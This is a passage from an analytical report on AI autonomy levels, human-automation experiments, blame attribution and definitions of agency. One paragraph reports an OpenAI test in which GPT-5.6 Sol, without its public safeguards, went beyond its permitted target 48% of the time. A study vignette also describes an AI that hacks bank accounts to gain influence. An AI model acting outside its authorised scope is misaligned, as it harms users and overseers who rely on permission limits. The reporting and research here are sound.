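| Coding agents | 2 to 4 | Claude Code's settings and Anthropic's usage records |
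| Browser agents | 4 to 5 | The AI Agent Index |
| Enterprise workflow agents | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 in operation | The AI Agent Index |
| Personal agents | Probably 3 to 5 | News reports of what they can do |
| Large teams of research agents | Probably 4 to 5 during a run | Reports of the Navier–Stokes run |

The last two ranges are provisional because they are based on descriptions rather than records of what users or staff did. Browser agents rank above coding agents, although they are not generally considered more capable.

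### Unused ability and unauthorised action

Anthropic calls the gap between what its models can handle and what people let them do a "deployment overhang". It notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need to do the task and Anthropic's is the time the agent ran.

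That difference could explain much of the gap in the longest turns. If agents are several times faster than people, a turn of 42 minutes may cover work that would take a person two or three hours. But the typical turn lasts 45 seconds, far less than the tests suggest the model could handle, so most users are giving it less freedom than it could use.

Users may be right to leave some of an agent's apparent ability unused. A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time, and few people would leave an employee who failed that often unsupervised. By Naam's figures, the horizon falls to minutes at 80% reliability on the messy work that companies actually assign. Much of the apparently unused ability is therefore ability that people can't yet rely on. There is some evidence from Anthropic's own staff that the rest is real. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success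 rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

An agent can also do more than its users allow. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A permission level is therefore a reliable guide to an agent's behaviour only if the model keeps to it or other software enforces it.

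## Checking whether effects change gradually or abruptly

A machine's level shows how much of the work it does, but not how this affects the people who use it. The effect might grow a little with each level or appear all at once at one of them. Psychologists have tested this by giving people similar tasks at several levels of automation and measuring how well they cope.

Two levels of automation are too few to show whether an effect is gradual or abrupt. If people make 5 errors with no automation and 45 with full automation, the extra 40 could have built up gradually or appeared all at once. More levels help, but they are only ranked, and nobody has measured the distances between them. Suppose errors rise by 5 between levels 2 and 3 and by 30 between levels 3 and 4. The effect may be abrupt, or levels 3 and 4 may just be further apart. To find out, an experimenter would have to build machines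 that fall between levels 3 and 4. The change is gradual, though steep, if the 30 errors spread out across the new machines, and abrupt if they all stay between two neighbours, however similar those neighbours are.

### Ten levels and thirty students

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which Endsley and Kaber tested an unusually large number of levels. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

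Thirty university students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for each one that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the task required a strategy. The student, the computer or both chose it, depending on the level of autonomy.

These ten levels differ from the 1978 ones. Each divides four functions between the person and the computer: monitoring the screen, proposing strategies, selecting one and carrying it out. The table omits monitoring because the student and the computer shared it at every level except the first, where the student did it alone, and the last, where the computer did.

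| Level | Proposes | Selects | Carries out | Notable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes missed |
| 2: Action support | Person | Person | Both | Many boxes dealt with |
| 3: Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Many boxes dealt with, but poor recovery after a failure |
| 4: Shared control | Both | Person | Both | Fewer boxes dealt with than at levels 2 and 3 |
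| 5: Decision support | Both | Person | Computer | Fewer boxes dealt with than at levels 2 and 3 |
| 6: Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Better understanding of the task |
| 7: Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Very few boxes missed |
| 8: Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Very few boxes missed and better understanding, but poor recovery |
| 9: Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding |
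| 10: Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding |

Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked questions to measure situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next.

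The effects neither changed steadily along the scale nor jumped at a single level. Students recovered worst after levels 3 and 8, which are far apart on the scale but both let them line up boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley thought the students had concentrated on future targets and lost track of the present. Sharing the job of proposing strategies between student and computer also gave worse results than leaving it entirely to either one, so in that respect the middle of the scale was worse than either end.

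Some of this unevenness comes from the numbering, because the computer doesn't always do more of everything at a higher level. The person regains part of the work of carrying out the strategy from level 3 to level 4, and part of the work of proposing a strategy from level 7 to level 8.

Ten levels would be enough to show the rough shape of an effect, but thirty students are too few. If each trial used one level, each level had on average only six trials with failures. The experiment supports the claim that the effects depend on which function the computer takes over better than it supports any claim about the exact shape of a curve.

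### The boundary between information and action

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend a pattern they had reported in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As automation increases, people and machines together perform better while everything works, but people cope worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. For example, a surgeon with a more automatic guidance system might usually work faster and more accurately, but make worse mistakes when the system gives wrong directions.

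The meta-analysis ranked the versions of the automation within each experiment from least to most automatic. It then measured how closely this ranking matched the order of the results, using a correlation that runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (exactly the same).

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
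| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The workload result was borderline, and one of its entries looks wrong. The meta-analysis counted Endsley and Kaber's experiment as showing a strong rise in workload with automation, but their own summary reports lower workload when the computer selected the strategy. Correcting this would strengthen the overall trend.

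The harm seemed to be concentrated at the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects actions. A hospital computer crosses this boundary when it recommends a treatment as well as working out a diagnosis. In six experiments that compared versions on both sides, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep better track of the situation, so they are better prepared to take over.

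In the research on automation, this is the best candidate for an abrupt change, but the evidence is thin. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the figure of −0.90 rests on those two. The same small group ran both, and it included two people who later co-wrote the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis team also looked for the boundary only after seeing the main results, which makes a chance pattern more likely.

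The method cannot distinguish a step from a slope either. The correlation is Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of levels and checks whether the results are in the expected order:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

If people make 10, 20, 30 and 40 errors at four successive levels, all six pairs are in the expected order, so τ is 1. If they make 10, 11, 39 and 40 errors, τ is still 1, despite the large jump in the middle. The meta-analysis also treated two results as tied unless they differed by a statistically significant amount, so it could miss a series of small changes altogether. Its general conclusion was that every increase in automation seems to add some risk and that the risk grows most when the automation starts to select actions, which describes a gradual rise that is steepest at that point.

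The boundary also comes early on the scales. An airliner's collision-avoidance system is already past it, because it gives the pilots instructions. On the 1978 list, the computer begins to offer options at level 2, well before level 6, where it acts unless somebody stops it. Even if people's performance drops sharply at this boundary, there were machines on both sides of it long before modern AI.

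*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment with twelve professional pilots that tested a boundary higher on the scale. With partial automation, the computer found and identified targets while the pilot decided when to fire. With full automation, the computer also decided when to fire. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task with partial automation than with full. This result supports keeping the decision to fire with a person, which is close to where the Pentagon draws its line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. But the experiment's only other condition was fully manual control, so it cannot show whether performance would have dropped suddenly or gradually between partial and full automation.

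### Licensed operators in a simulated nuclear plant

Students can learn a game with coloured boxes in minutes, but nuclear operators train for years. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how people coped after a failure, and it found no effect from the amount of automation.

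Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported a test in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The expected effects on workload and handling failures did not appear.

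The rise in awareness was large. In early results, apparently from the same experiment, the amount of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness that other factors left unexplained. Jamieson and Skraaning got this figure by testing for a straight-line trend across the four conditions. A steady rise would produce such a trend, but one big jump could too, so the test does not show whether awareness rose gradually or abruptly.

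Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their prediction properly:

- **What failed.** A valve in the simulated plant refused to close, but the computer support kept working. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the support itself fails.
- **What counted as awareness.** The crews rated how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
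- **How many took part.** There were eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to detect a real difference in how they handled failures.
- **What was missing.** The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between good days and bad ones.
- **What the crews thought.** The operators themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

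The objection about the valve is the most serious, because automation that helps crews deal with faults should help when a fault occurs. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five points in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion about complex workplaces.

Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment removes any reason to assume that results from students apply to experts, though it does not refute the lumberjack effect. They accept that the 2014 findings could guide designers of simple systems. Many experiments also stage several failures in one session, so participants learn to expect them, whereas an operator of reliable equipment may work for years before the first failure. It is therefore plausible that effects change steeply at the boundary between information and action in simple laboratory tasks, but nobody has shown that they do so in a control room.

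### Drivers who may look away

The driver's duty to watch the road ends between SAE levels 2 and 3, a boundary that does not depend on statistics. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of experiments, concluded that the two kinds of driving are "markedly different", because only the highly automated car lets the driver attend to something else.

The review is good evidence of a large difference between level 1 and level 3 or above, but it skips level 2, so it is poor evidence that the change is abrupt. Vasta and Biondi (2025) examine level 2 in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* and describe the earlier research as mixed. Some experiments found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, although they were still required to watch it. If that is right, drivers start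 paying less attention before the SAE boundary, and their behaviour changes more gradually than the rule does.

The same 2014 review suggests that the driver's other activities matter more than the type of system. With both systems, drivers who did something unrelated to driving had worse situation awareness than in manual driving. The more automatic car distracts drivers indirectly, by making such activities easier.

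Handover experiments that time how quickly drivers take back control from one level 3 system can show whether ten seconds' warning is enough. Because they measure only one level, they cannot show whether taking over becomes harder gradually or suddenly as automation increases.

### Who caused the harm

An abrupt change might also appear in how people judge a machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American volunteers to read a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. The volunteers then rated the AI and its user from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

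In the main comparison, 159 people each read one of three versions. In the low-autonomy version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In the medium version, the user only asks it to make money, and it chooses hacking. In the high version, the AI decides by itself that money would give it more influence, then chooses hacking to get the money.

| Average rating | Low: user sets goal and means | Medium: AI chooses means | High: AI chooses goal and means |
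|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a cause | 62 | 80 | 78 |
| User as a cause | 82 | 51 | 48 |
| Blame for the AI | 47 | 74 | 73 |
| Blame for the user | 87 | 50 | 49 |

The gap between the two causal ratings was moderately large in each version. The user was rated higher in the low version, by 0.52 standard deviations of the gap, and the AI was rated higher in the medium and high versions, by 0.69 and 0.58. The reported group sizes add up to 162, three more than the number recruited, but such a small discrepancy could hardly produce these differences.

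The ratings change sharply between low and medium autonomy and barely change after that, which looks like a step. The position of the step is surprising because people rated an AI that chose how to do what it was told almost the same as one that chose its own goal.

However, the user's intention also changes between the low and medium versions, from ordering a crime to making an innocent request. The ratings might therefore reflect the user's guilt rather than the AI's independence. Three versions are also too few to show where an abrupt change occurs. A larger experiment could add a user who tells the AI to get money "by any means", or one who gives it a list of methods that includes hacking. Ratings for those stories might fall between the existing ones.

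Carro and Lagnado's next experiment helps with the question of kinds because it swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. The instructor's causal rating fell by about 30 points between the low and medium versions in both cases, from 82 to 51 for a human and from 56 to 27 for an AI. Since a similar drop appears when the one acting with more freedom is a human, it seems to depend on who chose the crime, not on anything peculiar to AI.

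People still judged humans and AIs differently. They gave a human hacker who followed orders a causal rating of 84, and an AI that did the same a 62. Carro and Lagnado suggest that readers see a person as freer to refuse than an AI. The ratings are evidence of what people believe about AI, and those beliefs may be wrong.

The ratings also shifted when the story described the same events in more detail. In another experiment, the AI consisted of a language model that made the plan and a separate software agent that carried it out. The user still only asked for money, but the user's causal rating fell to 25, about half its value when the story described a single AI. Adding a developer who had skipped the safety tests also reduced the user's rating but hardly changed the AI's. Lawyers and juries may well reason this way, so the results matter for liability. But the ratings are a poor guide to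 what kind of machine the AI is, because the user's rating roughly halved when the story described the AI as two parts.

### Steps in people and differences between machines

The ideal experiment on AI agents would give everyone the same agent, randomly assign each person to one of the five autonomy levels in Feng and colleagues' scheme, plant a mistake in the agent's work and record who noticed. Anthropic's records of Claude Code cannot replace such an experiment, because users chose their own settings. Experienced users, who switch off approval more often, may also be better at spotting mistakes.

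Even a clear step in such an experiment would not prove that the agents on either side of it were different kinds of machine. All five would use the same AI model, so the step would have to come from the settings and how people respond to them. Similarly, telling a driver it is now safe to read a newspaper could change the driver's awareness within seconds without changing the car.

Finding no abrupt change would also prove little, because machines that work differently can affect people in the same way. Owners of quartz and clockwork watches, for example, may be equally punctual. To infer a difference between machines from their effects on people, an experimenter would have to change only how the machine works and keep the person's role, instructions and information the same. One group could get advice from a program that follows written rules, and another could get identical advice from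 a model that had learned from data. If neither group knew which it had, any difference in how well they coped would be hard to explain, because nothing they could see would have changed.

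## Testing for a property that separates agents from tools

People's reactions to a machine cannot show what kind of machine it is, so the claim that AI is the first agent must rest on a property of the machines themselves that distinguishes AI from earlier machines. Several definitions of an agent might include such a property.

This section applies the definitions to five machines: a plain thermostat, a basic autopilot, AlphaGo, a driverless taxi such as Waymo's, and a coding agent such as Claude Code with approval switched off. A definition supports the claim only if it excludes the thermostat and the autopilot and includes the other three. Verdicts without a named source are this report's own, and the researchers who proposed the definitions might dispute them.

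### Sensing, acting and having an agenda

In their 1995 textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent very broadly, as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as motors. All five machines meet this definition. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that every computer program does too, if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Russell and Norvig offered the idea as a way to analyse systems, not to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

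To separate agents from ordinary programs, Franklin and Graesser defined an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails this test because its output normally has no effect on its later input, and because it stops after each run. A spell checker run on a finished document usually fails too, but one that corrects mistakes as someone types might pass.

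A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, as they admit, because heating the room changes the temperature it measures, and because they count a goal that a designer built in as the machine's own agenda. The autopilot qualifies for the same reasons, and so do the three AI systems, at least during a game, a trip or a job. The definition excludes some ordinary software but not all of it, and it doesn't require learning.

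Requiring an agent to communicate would exclude a simple thermostat. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* traces the idea of degrees of agency to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who in 1995 included the ability to interact with other agents even in their "weak notion" of agency. But some machines without modern AI can communicate with each other. When two airliners are on course to collide, their collision-avoidance systems exchange signals so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

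### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test based on cause and effect. An agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

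The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, its chance is 30%.

An experimenter can test whether the mouse is an agent as follows:

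1. Change one effect of its choice and keep everything else the same. For example, put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose.
2. Repeat the trial until the mouse has had time to learn about the change.
3. Check whether it now chooses differently. With either change, an agent that wants the cheese would choose left. On the slippery ice, choosing left is the best way to end up on the right.
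4. Cut the connection between the choice and its results, for instance by putting the mouse in the same square whatever it chooses. If it stops responding to changes in the cheese's location, it had been responding for the sake of the results, so its choice was a decision.

A similar step identifies the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice. That would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

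Kenton and colleagues applied the test to a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room instead of warming it. An existing thermostat would not adapt, so it fails. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the original passes if its design process counts as part of the system. The same is true of most AI systems trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts to different effects but the finished system does not.

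Kenton and colleagues think that people looking for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created a system in their analysis. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a rival definition that excludes this process. A test used to support the claim that AI is an agent, not a tool, must also exclude it, because otherwise a thermostat would count as an agent.

A basic autopilot, considered apart from its designers, also fails the test. If a mechanic connected its controls backwards, the autopilot would push the aircraft further off course. AlphaGo would mostly fail, since its trained network would keep playing for territory even if the rules were changed so that the player with less territory won. A driverless taxi might allow for longer braking distances on a wet road but would probably not cope with reversed steering.

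The coding agent does better. Suppose the command for running a project's tests now deletes them, and a note in the project's instructions explains this. The agent can read the note and choose another command, even though its training ended long before the change. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell a person about such a change in ordinary language, and the same is true of a language model.

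This is good evidence that coding agents differ from thermostats, but it doesn't classify AI as a whole as either an agent or a tool. Some older machines also adapted. One of the X-15 rocket planes that NASA flew in the 1960s had a control system that adjusted its own responses as the air thinned and the control surfaces became less effective.

If the X-15 fails the test because it followed a fixed rule, with the aircraft's behaviour as one of the inputs, then the coding agent fails too, because its note is an input to a fixed neural network. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes.

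### Comparing two explanations

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached agency through prediction. People can use the laws of physics to predict how a stone will fall, but they usually predict a chess player's moves by asking what the player wants and believes. Dennett called the second method the intentional stance and held that it is justified for any system whose behaviour it helps to predict, including a machine.

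Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. An observer compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. In one, the system is a device that responds to each input by a rule. In the other, it is an agent that tries, with some mistakes, to reach a goal. If *A* and *D* are the probabilities of the observed behaviour under the agent and device explanations, and the observer starts with no preference between them, then:

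probability that it is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The odds below follow from their results.

| What the triangle did | Odds that it was an agent |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Hundreds of millions to 1 against |
| Went straight to a balloon | About 940 to 1 in favour |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | About 100,000 to 1 in favour |
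| Moved at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 against |

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. It looked like an agent if the observer allowed for changes of goal, and like a device otherwise. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions, and they call the probability subjective.

They calculated no odds for real machines but discussed two of the five informally. Dennett had called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. They put it on a "knife edge" because its two descriptions, "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature", are about equally simple. AlphaGo's network is much easier to describe as trying to win at Go than as a huge list of numbers.

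By the same reasoning, the basic autopilot is close to the thermostat, while the taxi and the coding agent are close to AlphaGo. This grouping nearly fits the claim, but it separates simple behaviour from complicated behaviour, whether or not AI produced it. Dennett was already applying the intentional stance to chess computers in the 1980s, and the European Commission does not count a chess program that searches by fixed rules as AI.

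Kenton and colleagues objected that the method reveals little about a system with very few possible actions, because no description can be much shorter than a list of what the system does. They also objected that it relies only on what the system actually did, so it could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent with the goal of stopping the water.

### Forethought and self-reflection

Margaryan's denial that AI is an agent rests on a much more demanding list, which matches that of the psychologist Albert Bandura. Bandura, in *Agency*, describes four functions:

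- **Intentionality:** people form intentions, including plans for carrying them out.
- **Forethought:** they set goals and foresee the likely results of their actions.
- **Self-reactiveness:** they regulate their own behaviour.
- **Self-reflectiveness:** they examine their abilities, the soundness of their thoughts and the meaning of what they pursue.

The thermostat and the autopilot have none of these functions. AlphaGo has a narrow kind of forethought, since it simulates possible moves before choosing one, and the taxi predicts what other road users will do. A coding agent can write a plan, predict what a change will do, test its work and revise it. Judged only by its behaviour, it has some of the first three functions.

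A coding agent falls short of the fuller description in Bandura's *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency* (2018), where self-reactiveness means judging oneself by standards one has adopted and responding with approval or disapproval. The coding agent's standards come from its developers and users. Bandura calls self-reflection the most distinctly human part of agency, and current AI is weak at it. In Epoch AI's tests, recent models preferred their own output to better work by people.

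All five machines are tools on a strict reading of Bandura's functions, so there is no break between AI and earlier technology. On a looser reading, the machines have these functions to different degrees. Neither reading supports Harari's claim that AI is an agent, not a tool. The list was also an account of human agency, so it shows what machines lack compared with people better than it shows how they differ from one another.

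Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because the systems work within the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. This describes AlphaGo well but a coding agent less well, because each user gives the coding agent different goals that its developers never listed, though the agent still does not set those goals itself.

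### Agency in five dimensions

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces the single test with five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness** is seeking or maintaining certain states despite disturbances. A bacterium has it, but a pocket calculator does not.
- **Autonomy** begins with starting to act unprompted. A high level also requires learning, because the designer still largely controls a machine whose responses are all built in.
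- **Efficacy** is affecting the world without someone else's help.
- **Planning** requires the system to have learned that a step can be useful because of what it makes possible later.
- **Intentionality** is acting for reasons that the system can reflect on and then endorse or reject.

Dung treats a minimal level of goal-directedness as necessary for the other four, so a system without it is not an agent at all. As with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles, one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less of one in others.

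The thermostat has some goal-directedness, starts heating unprompted, and warms the room by itself. On Dung's account, a chatbot without tools neither acts unprompted nor changes its surroundings by itself, so the thermostat scores higher on two of the five dimensions.

Planning comes closest to separating AI from the older machines. Dung excludes built-in planning because planning adds to agency only if the system has some flexibility. The thermostat and the autopilot fail because they have learned nothing, and the fixed-rule chess computer fails because its planning is built in, however many moves it looks ahead. AlphaGo and the coding agent pass, and the taxi probably does too.

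Even so, learned planning dates back at least to the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM looked ahead and improved through practice. If Samuel's program counts as AI, the break comes some 70 years before the coding agents. The claim would also be nearly true by definition, since people now often use learning to tell AI from other software. And Dung would not call these systems the first agents, because all living things and some simpler machines already have minimal goal-directedness.

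### Learning in use and taking on any task

Harari's stricter test requires a machine to change in ways its makers could not foresee. If this means learning after release, present AI does poorly. The models behind coding agents usually stay the same until the company replaces them, and AlphaGo did not retrain itself during a match. An agent can use what it discovers during a job and save notes for later ones, but this learning is limited, much like that of a person with a notebook and no long-term memory.

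If the test is whether a machine learns while in use, the Nest thermostat ranks above AlphaGo. The Nest, which went on sale in 2011, learned when its owner liked the house warm and set its own schedule. It resembles Harari's imaginary coffee machine, though it did not invent anything new.

The other feature that people often call new is the ability to attempt almost any task stated in ordinary language. Of the five machines, only the coding agent has it. A user can ask it to repair a program, analyse a spreadsheet or draft a letter, and it works out the steps. Earlier computers could also do many kinds of work, but a person had to turn each task into exact instructions first.

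Generality is the clearest difference between the coding agent and everything before it, but it separates some AI systems from others. AlphaGo and the taxi are narrow, like the thermostat. Generality also comes in degrees, and it isn't the same as agency, since a chatbot that can only talk may be as general as a model with software tools.

Companies' definitions of an agent don't establish what separates agents from tools. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which would also cover a dishwasher. Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own work and use of tools, and the language model requirement alone excludes all earlier machines.

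### The results

| Criterion | Thermostat | Autopilot | AlphaGo | Driverless taxi | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses and acts (Russell and Norvig) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pursues an agenda over time (Franklin and Graesser) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts if its actions have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | No | Mostly no | Partly | Yes, if it can find out |
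| Easier to explain as an agent (Dennett; Orseau and colleagues) | Borderline | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has all four functions of human agency (Bandura) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Has learned to plan (Dung) | No | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Learns after release | No | No | No | Not by itself | Partly, through notes |
| Attempts almost any task in ordinary language | No | No | No | No | Largely |

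Learned planning is the only criterion that excludes both older machines and probably includes all three AI systems. Generality excludes every earlier machine but includes only some current AI. The remaining criteria either group old machines with new ones or misclassify some cases.

Defenders of each criterion have an answer:

| Criterion | What a defender could say |
|---|---|
| Senses and acts | The definition is broad on purpose, and engineers can still compare how well different agents perform. |
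| Pursues an agenda | A thermostat is a very simple agent. Extra requirements, such as learning, can pick out a narrower group. |
| Adapts to different effects | The X-15 handled a kind of change that its engineers expected, while a coding agent can handle many that nobody expected. |
| Easier to explain as an agent | Borderline results are correct for borderline machines. |
| Four functions of human agency | Planning and checking are not enough without standards and values of one's own, so AI is still a tool. |
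| Has learned to plan | A plan that the designer built in belongs to the designer. Samuel's program was an early case of AI, so it fits the claim. |
| Learns after release | Saved notes change what the agent does next, and later systems may learn more fully. |
| Attempts almost any task | Working out the steps used to be the person's job, and a machine that takes it over has crossed an important line. |

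Someone could also combine criteria and define an agent as a machine that acts without approval, adapts when its actions have new effects and takes on almost any task. Coding agents would largely meet this definition, and every earlier machine would fail it. But it would exclude AlphaGo, Harari's main example, and readers might suspect that it was designed to fit coding agents. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition they reviewed in 1996, including their own, had grown out of the examples its author already had in mind.

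## Judging whether a continuum defeats the claim of a break

No criterion of agency puts every AI system on one side and every earlier machine on the other, so it is tempting to conclude that AI is simply the latest machine on a long scale. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. Autonomy comes in degrees.
2. Machines older than AI already occupy many of those degrees.
3. Therefore AI does not differ from earlier technology in kind.

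The claim that autonomy comes in degrees is nearly right. An agent takes many actions in a job, and its owner can require approval for all of them, nine in ten, half or none, so its autonomy over the whole job can vary in very small steps. A single action may have no halfway point, because a program either waits for approval before it sends an email or it doesn't.

The claim about older machines holds for autonomy but not for other dimensions. Watt's governor ran without an operator in the 1780s, and in 1980 the Phalanx gun selected its own targets. Neither could do anything else, and no machine before AI comes near the top of a scale of generality.

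The conclusion does not follow from either claim without the further assumption that small differences never add up to a difference in kind. Philosophers have known since ancient Greece that this sort of assumption leads to absurdity.

The older machines still seriously weaken Harari's claim, but this objection doesn't depend on the continuum. A single thermostat is a counterexample to the claim that no machine before AI acted by itself, whether or not other machines fall between the thermostat and a coding agent.

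### The heap

A million grains of sand piled up make a heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Anyone who accepts both statements and removes the grains one at a time must eventually call a single grain a heap. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap.

Mahtani (2018) points out in *Vagueness* that every theory of vagueness has to offer a way out of the paradox of the heap. On the epistemic theory, some exact number of grains is the minimum for a heap, but nobody can know it. On the degree theory, "this is a heap" becomes gradually less true as grains are removed. Supervaluationists say that a statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the border. These theories differ in their logic, but all of them let people say that a million grains can make a heap and that one grain does not. Denying a distinction because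 its border is vague is therefore a fallacy.

The same fallacy can arise with autonomy. One could argue that a program needing approval for each of the 100 actions in a job is a tool, that removing one approval can't turn a tool into an agent, and that the program is therefore still a tool when it needs no approvals. But one could also start by calling the program that needs no approvals an agent, add approvals one at a time, and conclude that it is still an agent when a person approves every action. Because the same reasoning supports both conclusions, it cannot settle whether AI is a tool or an agent.

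According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, a paradox of this kind also needs a series of cases ordered on a dimension that determines whether the word applies. The number of grains determines whether something is a heap, provided the grains stay suitably arranged. Autonomy determines whether something is an agent only on some definitions. Margaryan also requires forethought and self-reflection, and Harari's stricter test requires learning, so an unbroken range of autonomy would not refute either position.

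### Boiling water and nightfall

Smooth variation is compatible with two kinds of real difference. One is an abrupt change that occurs when a smoothly varying quantity reaches a threshold. For example, water on a stove at sea level warms steadily until it reaches 100 °C, then starts to boil.

Day turns into night gradually, with no point at which one becomes the other. Astronomers define the end of civil twilight as the moment when the sun is six degrees below the horizon, but that is a convention, like the Pentagon's line between kinds of weapon. Day and night are still very different, since full sunlight is more than a hundred thousand times brighter than moonlight.

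If AI is like boiling water, something must change abruptly as its autonomy or ability rises. There is little evidence of this so far. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially with no jump that stands out, and experiments on automation have not firmly established a sudden change in how people cope with it.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argued that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for a failed test, and the bomb changed world politics almost at once. They argued that AGI would have neither property, because companies would still need years to build products around it, train staff and reorganise their work. Electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy.

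They made one exception, allowing that there might be "some discontinuities in impact" if AI systems could improve AI research without limit. This is the most serious candidate for a break. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic is evidence of acceleration, but progress could continue at a faster rate for a long time without a break.

Parts of the essay are already out of date. In May 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan could say that nobody had released a useful travel-booking agent, but by December 2026 OpenAI and Meta both had agents that shop and send email for millions of people. That is fast for a product, but it is weaker evidence of how long hospitals or factories will take to change their work, which was the essay's main point.

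Nightfall is a better comparison, though only on some dimensions. A thermostat is already about as autonomous as a machine can be at keeping a room warm, so AI adds little there. But the length of task that a machine can complete has grown from seconds to about a working week, with many models in between. No single model marks the border, yet the two ends are very different. For generality, the change came within AI rather than at its beginning, since AlphaGo is as narrow as a thermostat.

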